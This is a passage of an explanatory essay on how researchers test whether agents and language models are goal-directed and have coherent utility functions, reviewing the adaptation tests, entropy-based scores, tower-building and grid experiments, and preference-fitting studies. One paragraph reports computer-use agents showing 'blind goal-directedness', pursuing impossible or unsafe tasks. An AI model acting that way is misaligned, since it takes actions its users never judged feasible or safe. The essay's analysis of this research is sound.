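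Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would flow past it. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does meet it, because it would change them if it found out that its customers had become more or less sensitive to price.

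### Moving the cheese

To test the mouse on ice, we put it in the middle square many times, with the cheese on the right nine times in ten, until its behaviour settles and it goes right. Then we put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, without changing the ice, and run many more trials. A mouse that goes right for the sake of the cheese will start going left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will keep going right.

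Repeated trials let the mouse learn about the change and let us estimate its decision rule, which we couldn't do from a single choice. The change must also be large enough to alter the best choice. If we lowered the probability that the cheese is on the right only from 0.9 to 0.8, going right would still be best, so even a mouse that noticed the change would keep going right.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure for drawing the graph of mechanisms. They hold all but two variables fixed, vary one, and see whether the other responds. If the mouse's decision rule changes when only the placement of the cheese changes, they draw an arrow from mU to mD.

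### Separating ends from means

The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice. Does it care about its position in itself, or only as a way to get the cheese?

We can find out by making the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse goes, and giving the mouse time to learn this. Then we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. If it wants only the cheese, it will ignore the change. If it still changes its choice to end up on the right, it wants to be there for some other reason, perhaps because that square is warmer.

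A further experiment rules out reflexes. Suppose a mouse turns automatically towards wherever the cheese usually is. It passes the first test, since it turns left when we move the cheese to the left. So we put the mouse on a conveyor belt that carries it to a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese now has no reason to respond when we move the cheese, but a mouse acting on reflex still turns towards it.

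| Experiment | Wants the cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Turns by reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese | Choice changes | No change | Choice changes |
| Make the cheese random, then change the ice | No change | Choice changes | No change |
| Make the choice ineffective, then move the cheese | No change | No change | Choice changes |

In general, a variable is an end for the agent if the agent's rule still responds to changes in how the variable is produced after we cut the variable's own effects, but stops responding once we cut the effects of the agent's decision. The procedure labels such a variable as a utility and the variable whose rule responds as a decision.

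We can't tell from these labels whether the agent wants more or less of the thing it cares about. We would normally infer that from the direction in which it adapts. But Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational mouse, which hates cheese and always picks what it likes least, would behave like the mouse that loves cheese in all three experiments.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions:

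1. *Connected agents.* Causal paths link each agent's decisions and utilities into a single group, which it shares with no other agent.
2. *Optimal response.* After any combination of changes to the mechanisms, every agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation.
3. *Consistent tie-breaking.* An agent that finds several policies equally good always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
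4. *Only decisions adapt for a purpose.* No other variable's mechanism changes for the sake of its effects.
5. *Free experiments.* We can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way we like, and the agents can learn that we have done so.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, because it excludes some cases they would like to cover. If a robot and the person it helps share a utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose the gardener's neighbour leaves a sack of compost at her gate some weeks. She waters more when she expects compost, and some of the water reaches his roses. His habit of leaving compost therefore gets his roses watered, but no single sack affects them, because she waters before she sees it. With her habit held fixed, he has no reason to adapt, so the procedure treats his gifts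 as chance events.

Optimal response is a much harder condition for real systems to meet. The mouse would have to notice every change we made, including combinations no mouse has ever met, and find the best policy each time.

Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions that are enough to find decisions. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. We must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. The procedure then finds every decision, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

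If we can't assume that a system responds optimally, adaptation is stronger evidence for a goal than failure to adapt is against one. If the mouse follows the cheese from one square to the other, and stops responding once its choice has no effect, its behavior is hard to explain without a goal. If it keeps going right, it may have no goal, or it may have failed to notice the change or be unable to work out what to do about it.

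### Where does the agent end?

The test usually finds no agent in an installed thermostat or a frozen policy, but finds one if we include the thermostat's designers or the policy's training process. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight rather than a defect, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Before running the test, we have to specify what belongs to the system and how long it has to adapt. If we know only that a controller adapts together with its training process, we should expect it to keep doing what used to work until someone retrains it.

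This distinction is hard to apply to language models. Even after a developer freezes a model's parameters, the model may choose differently if we tell it that the cheese has moved. We could describe this either as the policy adapting or as the same policy receiving a different input.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the procedure's result depends too much on which variables are treated as mechanisms. We could treat the location of the cheese as a mechanism, to which the mouse's rule adapts, or as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The two models describe essentially the same situation, but the procedure finds an agent only in the first. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism.

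We can also divide one system into several agents. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each act and an actor picks the act with the best prediction. If we change how acts affect the world but hold the critic's rule fixed, the actor doesn't respond, because it relies only on the critic's predictions. If we let the critic's rule change, the critic adapts to keep its predictions accurate. Kenton and colleagues therefore find two agents: the actor, which aims for high predictions, and the critic, which aims for accurate ones. If we treat the two as a single unit, that unit aims for reward. Both descriptions are correct, but treating the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to affect the world.

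*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a general version of this point, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency, whether the system is a rock, a thermostat or a robot, must be relative to a frame of reference. The answer still isn't arbitrary, because once we have fixed the variables, the boundary and the time allowed, we can test by experiment whether the thermostat adapts.

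### Agents and devices

Sometimes we can't change how a system's acts affect the world, and can only watch what it does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing such behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "open if the gauge is dry", while an agent description gives a function that the system optimises. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the behaviour, and illustrates this with an object moving around a small grid.

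Suppose we start with even odds that the object is an agent or a device. The agent descriptions, averaged over possible goals, give the object's path a probability of 0.09, and the device descriptions give it 0.01. The probability that the object is an agent is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90 per cent. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the method gives simpler utility functions more weight at the start and allows the agent to act at random sometimes.

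Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of this method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, "it goes right" is already about as short as a description can be, so adding a goal can't make it simpler. The method also considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock in the drainpipe as an agent. The mouse's adaptation test works even with a single choice between two options, and the rock fails it.

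### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott and colleagues also start from behaviour, but they score systems instead of sorting them into two categories. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, builds on Dennett's idea that a goal should help us predict what a system does. It compares how well the best-fitting noisy maximiser of a utility function predicts the system's behaviour with how well random guessing does.

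In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, which are equally likely, and approaches it 80 per cent of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We can calculate the score in three steps:

1. Find the reliability b at which the noisy choice rule best predicts the mouse. Here b is about 0.69, which gives an 80 per cent chance of approaching the cheese.
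2. Average the natural logarithm of the probability that this rule gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Subtract the same average for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is 0.19. A mouse that always approached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0. The score measures how strongly the behaviour supports the hypothesis that the mouse is a maximiser over the hypothesis that it chooses at random. One choice by a mouse that approaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time typically multiplies the odds in favour of the maximiser by about 1.2, but twenty choices multiply them by about 47.

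Because we fit b separately for each utility function, the scale of the utilities doesn't matter. If we double them, the best b halves and the score stays at 0.19. If we fixed b at 1, doubling the utilities would make a mouse that always approached the cheese seem more goal-directed, even though its preferences would be the same.

The "maximum entropy" in the name refers to how MacDermott and colleagues choose the noisy maximiser. For each achievable level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision, this gives the noisy choice rule.

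If we don't know the utility function, we can try every function of some chosen variables and take the highest score. These variables must not include the system's own acts, because otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the twitching robot maximised a utility function over its own movements. We would therefore learn nothing useful from scoring a language model on producing the text it produces.

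### What the score leaves out

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards cheese. The fit includes negative values of b, which make worse options more likely, so perfect avoidance is as predictable as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. We could then tell whether the mouse approaches or avoids cheese, but not why.

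The score also can't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. The mouse on ice can affect whether it gets cheese only through its position, so it scores at least as high for its position as for getting cheese. To find out which it wants, we have to break the link between position and cheese.

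The measure doesn't exclude the rock either. If rocks come in ten sizes and only one blocks the pipe, a rock of that size gets the maximum score of ln 10, or about 2.3. But suppose there are two equally common pipe widths and two rock sizes, each of which blocks only one width. A rock that is always large then blocks the pipe half the time, no better than chance, and its score falls to 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score under such changes, which would combine the measure with the adaptation test, but they leave this to future work.

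They tried the measure on a small grid world in which an agent walks from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the drop. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They first tested policies that took the best step except for a fixed share of random ones:

| Share of random steps | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any reward |
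|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The scores fall as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that does the right thing nine times in ten, given that a perfect policy scored 37.8 in their other experiment. This may be partly because the scores are based on a noisy maximiser, which seldom makes very bad mistakes, whereas these policies' random steps were as likely to go towards the cliff as anywhere else. A low score can therefore mean that we have the right goal but the wrong model of the agent's errors.

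In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. Perfect policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for the actual reward. The general fall makes sense because more policies succeed by accident when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The best score for any reward stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming only for those.

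With one goal square, the best score the search found for any reward was 34.3, lower than the actual reward's score of 37.8. This shouldn't happen if the actual reward is among the candidates. The search adjusts a neural network step by step and can miss the best function, so its results are only lower bounds on the best possible score.

The measure also has practical limits. We need to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the calculations may be too slow for large problems. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different step at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a definition that they consider easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in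 only a few situations. They have tested it mainly in toy environments.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

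goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 18 cm and the model's 17 cm, the model's score is 2/3.

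Other tasks required a model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build them while the program sometimes changed the model's moves at random or inserted distracting text from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but even these two seemed to fall slightly short when gathering information.

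Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, said it should probably measure them several times, and then continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

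The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers tested how readily models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. If training has also taught a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, the model may stop measuring to pursue that goal instead. The score also depends on the assumptions that the model knows how to combine the smaller tasks and that a small task needs less motivation than a large one.

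Other models have the opposite fault. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that agents operating a computer showed "blind goal-directedness" in an average of 80.8 per cent of its tests, pursuing a goal without regard to whether it was feasible, safe or sensible. The lowest rates were 63.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 65.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the tasks were impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk.

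Such persistence is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem, because an agent that wants an outcome has no reason to keep trying once it knows that it cannot bring the outcome about. The agents may not have noticed that the task was impossible, or they may have been carrying out the instruction without regard to its result. We could test which by telling them how large the disk is and seeing whether they stop. Both this persistence and the tower-builders' lack of effort could come from checking too little before acting.

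### A useless key

A more recent study comes close to the test for ends and means. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. They rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well the model did, so it was not simply following a habit such as heading for one corner.

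In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key first. The researchers then removed the door, so the key no longer helped the model reach the goal. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

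So the key was mostly, but not entirely, a means. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association. We could test whether the key had become, to a small degree, an end in itself by moving it and by making the model's moves ineffective, as with the mouse on the conveyor belt. The study also didn't change what each move did. A stricter test of adaptation would be to make "up" move the agent down, tell the model, and see whether it adjusts.

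Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's beliefs by training small classifiers to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The classifiers got about 70 per cent of the squares right and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

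This is the right kind of evidence for separating false beliefs from missing goals, but it is weaker than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal, so many wrong moves would be optimal by chance even on an unrelated map. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better, with about 87 per cent optimal there and 82.5 per cent optimal on the reconstructed grid.

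Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model acts on its internal map by replacing parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the classifiers had found the map had no effect, so the model may not use that copy of the map to choose its moves.

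## Are the choices of language models coherent enough to fit a utility function?

In the grid and block experiments, researchers gave the language models a goal. Other researchers give a model no goal and ask which of two outcomes it would prefer. The answers are stated preferences, since nothing happens as a result. If one utility function can predict thousands of these answers, the model has a utility function in the least demanding sense.

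### Fitting a utility to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried this on 23 language models, which newer ones have since replaced. They used 500 one-line outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Their method has six steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes, A and B, and ask which it would prefer. It must answer with one letter.
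2. Ask ten times at a "temperature" of 1, which lets the answers vary. (At temperature 0, a model always gives its likeliest answer.)
3. Swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times, so that a habit of answering "A" cancels out.
4. Repeat with other pairs. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers concentrated on outcomes that they had seldom compared and that seemed close in utility.
5. Fit a random-utility model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ.
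6. Test the fitted utilities on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

The fitted model predicts that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose the first Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent, of the time. This is a noisy choice rule with a slightly different curve from the earlier one and a separate amount of noise for each outcome.

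As models got larger, the predictions became more accurate and preference cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were made by coin toss. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fit on seven newer models and four topics, and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average.

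Mazeika and colleagues then tested expected utility. They included lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing among the options, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. The models could have failed this test, because the scale of the fitted utilities comes from how often the models' answers vary, and the method does not force that scale to agree with choices between lotteries. The result also held when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance that a party would win an election.

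Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 short scenarios in which one of two starting situations was more likely to lead to a good ending. The utilities of the starting situations matched their chances of ending well more closely in larger models. The match was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The fitted utilities therefore seem to reflect ordinary beliefs about cause and effect.

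The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained a linear probe to predict each outcome's fitted utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as it read the outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. So the activity contains information about what the model will choose. To show that the model uses this information, we would have to alter the activity and see whether the model's choices change.

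### Making an outcome better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that fitting a utility to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the same collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. GPT-5.5 checked that the seven levels were in the right order. The researchers then compared every level with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, running ten trials in each order of presentation.

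This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of levels 1 to 7 over one fixed alternative. A coherent chooser should pick an outcome at least as often when that outcome improves, so a curve passes only if it never falls. The researchers also tested whether each curve had a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with an upward trend: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
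|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning, and even with reasoning it did no better than the much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B (60.0 per cent). Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply rise with capability. This needn't contradict the earlier study, which used a different measure and included some very small models. Part of the rise that study found may come from models becoming able to answer such questions at all.

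Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 worse. The gains are hard to interpret because a flat curve also passes. A model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome every time gets a perfect score, but that doesn't show whether it values the improvements. In all six models, fewer curves trended upward when reasoning was on, so some of the extra passes may be flat curves.

The models did have preferences between the levels. When the researchers asked them to compare two levels of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also used a rule to predict held-out choices from the level and the alternative. Given one trial in which the model chose the varied outcome and one in which it didn't, the rule predicted a higher probability of that choice for the first trial about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66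 per cent when the researchers shuffled the levels.

A good fit can occur alongside many reversals because one small dip fails a curve. Suppose a model chooses the seven levels 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75 and 90 per cent of the time. The drop from 50 to 45 is a single answer out of 20, but it fails the curve. The closest curve that never falls replaces the 50 and 45 with 47.5 and still accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation. Small chances of error also add up, because a curve passes only if all six steps go the right way. If each step had an independent 86 per cent chance of doing so, only about 41 per cent of curves would pass, which matches GPT-5.4's score without reasoning.

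Most such dips are not preference cycles. A model that prefers level 5 to level 4 has a cycle only if it usually chooses level 4 over the alternative and the alternative over level 5.

### Would a coherent chooser pass?

Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to pass on nearly 100 per cent of curves. That is right for a chooser that never makes errors, but a noisy one would pass on far fewer.

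They give rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent as an example of a curve that passes. Suppose these are a model's true probabilities, and its 20 answers at each level are independent. Its underlying preferences are perfectly ordered, but I calculate that its observed rates would be in order only 40 per cent of the time.

A more decisive model has the same problem. If it rejected the three lowest levels and accepted the other four, but erred once in every hundred trials, it would also pass only about 40 per cent of the time, because a single error among 20 answers can put two equal levels in the wrong order.

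Random variation between trials can't explain most of GPT-5.4's failures, so its 41.3 per cent is not what we should expect from a coherent but noisy model. The researchers ran every trial at temperature 0, where a model should give almost the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. Its 20 trials are therefore closer to two independent ones, one for each order. The test for an upward trend also overstates its evidence, because it counts the repeated answers as separate. The paper describes a way to check for sampling noise by simulating new answers from the observed rates, but reports no results from it.

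The failures more likely arise because the model reacts to the wording of particular descriptions. We could still call this noise, but it would be tied to the text, so repeating the trials would not average it out. To test this, we could write ten paraphrases of every level and average over them. A single utility function with errors would be a reasonable description of the model if the reversals disappeared, but not if they remained.

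Ajayi and colleagues argue that general imprecision can't explain the failures, because the failures are concentrated in certain subjects. Without reasoning, the models passed on 38 per cent of curves about personal freedom and 68 per cent of those about life and species. But the first figure comes from only three outcomes and the second from four, and the models also did badly on religion, a category with just one outcome.

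### One ordering or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose a different explanation for inconsistent choices. A model may have several coherent orderings and use different ones for different answers. The board of directors that preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X had this structure. If a model used each director's ordering a third of the time, it would choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often.

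One study tested seven openly available models on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two American cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. If a model has a single ordering of the items, and its errors follow the same random pattern for every item, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All the models violated this condition more than sampling noise could explain, even among answers to one wording with the options presented in one order.

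This rules out the simplest random-utility models, but not necessarily the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because theirs gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The language model should then choose A over B 92 per cent of the time, but A over C only 65 per cent, because the utility of C varies so much. These choices violate the condition even though the average utilities form a single ordering.

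Cycles are a more serious problem because unequal spreads can't produce them. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS-20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They therefore fitted a mixture of orderings. In each ordering k, item i has a score θᵢₖ, and the model uses that ordering with probability πₖ. It also tosses a coin a fraction αₖ of the time:

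P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. The number of orderings needed, counting rarely used ones as fractions, varied widely across models and topics. On the dilemmas about the car, Gemma 4 31B needed one and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Gemma 4 31B also needed one for cities and isotopes, but about three for jokes.

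Several orderings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. It took nearly five orderings to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of cities, even though only one ordering is correct. The model presumably doesn't hold five competing views about city sizes, so the mixture must also be picking up patterns in its mistakes. The researchers claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. But if that description is right, averaging the answers would give a utility function that matches none of the individual orderings.

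### What a forced answer hides

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't directly express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that when they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it chose "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They argue that always choosing "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and show that averaging over the two orders makes the utilities fit better.

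Always choosing A could also mean that the model has a preferential gap, like the person who couldn't compare an apple with an orange. The three amounts the researchers report are too far apart to tell a gap from indifference. We would need to raise the offer in small steps and see how long the model keeps answering "A".

Averaging the percentages from the two orders can also make a real preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model's preference for x over y adds 0.5 to its log-odds of choosing x, and a bias towards the first option adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model chooses x 92 per cent of the time when x comes first and 18 per cent when x comes second. The average is 55 per cent, but without the bias it would choose x 62 per cent of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead, here 2.5 and −1.5, gives the correct 0.5.

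A weak preference can imply a large rate of exchange between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this by fitting a curve u(N) = a × ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. To use invented numbers, if a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan, the rate of exchange is exp(0.23/0.1), or about ten to one. Yet if the difference in utility between the two options has a standard deviation of 1, the model would save the Japanese group only 59 per cent of the time when the groups are equal in size. A tendency this slight might disappear if the model could decline to choose.

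In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let a model say that it was indifferent, and high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. If "always A" means indifference, the averaged data already include cases in which a model has no preference, which partly answers this criticism. But that doesn't cover cases where a model leans slightly one way when forced to choose and would have chosen "indifferent" if it could.

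Some later researchers allow neutral answers from the start. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two options in moral dilemmas. It leaves these answers out when ranking the model's values and reports separately how often the model gives them. Readers need both results, since a model's ranking could be perfectly consistent but based on only the few dilemmas in which it picked one of the two options.

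The evidence is mixed on whether models answer consistently when a question is presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or put the question after a long software task. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

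Both findings could be right. A list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid striking the Earth has such large differences in utility that rewording will hardly affect the correlation, even if it changes many close choices. A high correlation across the whole list therefore does little to support a claim that depends on close choices, such as the relative value of lives in two countries.

### Choosing between portfolios

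Choices about money are a cleaner test, because the experimenter can state exactly what each option is worth and how risky it is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with a stated average return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The sample included older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B.

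For the openly available models, the researchers could read the logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next words before it picks one. At temperature 1, the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" equals the log-odds of choosing A over B, so the logits are in effect the utilities in a noisy choice rule. Testing whether the model has a utility function over investments requires checking that its rankings agree from one question to the next, because any model that produces logits ranks the two letters within a single question.

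Instead of using Afriat's test for purchases, Buchanan and Foster measured six kinds of consistency, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Test | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|
| Answers with one of the letters offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Prefers a higher return at lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Has no preference cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reaches a point of indifference as an option gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
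| Treats two identical investments alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Keeps the same relative odds when a clearly worse third option appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Averaging log-odds over the different orders corrected for position in every comparison except the one between identical investments. The models were then consistent about return and risk but not about how the question presented them. When the two investments were identical, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B almost always chose the same letter. That costs an investor nothing, but the same bias could decide a choice between nearly equal investments.

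Economists call the condition in the last row "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It is not the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

The scores on the last two rows are also lower for models that have strong preferences. Gemma 4 31B got the lowest score for ignoring the third option, and Llama 3.1 8B the highest. But an extra percentage point of return shifts Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039. The third option's effect is therefore equivalent to very roughly 2 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4 for Llama. By that measure Llama is less consistent, and it looks better in the table because its choices are closer to random.

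Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility function

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, but β varied from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. With β = 0.0031, as for Qwen 3 8B, the utilities are 5.6 and 6.9, so the model should take the riskier investment. With β = 0.0114, as for Ministral 3 8B, they are 4.4 and −1.4, so it should take the safer one.

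A model whose preferences are consistent at one time may still reverse them later. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum later, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve. Under this kind of discounting, a preference for a larger, later reward can reverse as a smaller, earlier one gets closer. The researchers excluded models without a consistent discount curve from their main analysis, so the result doesn't show how common hyperbolic discounting is among models.

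Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to change its risk aversion. They adjusted the model until its log-odds matched those of an investor with a chosen β, then tested it on new pairs of investments. When the target β was 0.0045, they measured 0.00456, and when it was 0.0001, they measured 0.000087. Training also raised the model's score for treating identical investments alike from 0.836 to about 0.99. At least for this narrow set of choices, developers can train a model to fit a utility function they have chosen.

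## Do the preferences measured in language models guide what they do?

When developers train a model to choose like an investor with a given attitude to risk, we can predict how it will answer investment questions. If a utility function describes what a model wants, it should also explain the model's other actions that affect the same outcomes. The gardener's ranking of A, B and C predicts which lottery she will take, and also that she will mend a leaking hose and try again if the valve sticks.

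This test is stricter than a test of coherence, because a coherent ranking need not reflect what anyone wants. Gemma 4 31B's answers about which of two cities is larger fit a single ordering, but we wouldn't conclude that it wants cities to be large. Its answers about which of two outcomes is better might similarly reflect what it has learned about how people rank outcomes.

We can look instead at how hard an agent works for a reward. Suppose extra effort raises a writer's chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points, but the effort itself lowers her utility by 0.05. She should make the effort for a prize worth 2, since the expected gain is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but not for one worth 0.3, since the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If effort doesn't lower her utility, she should do her best for either prize.

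### Promising a model what it prefers

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tried this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used the fitted utilities that had predicted the models' forced choices well. The outcomes were either political policies or numbers of lives saved, for people of various religions or countries and for animals of various species.

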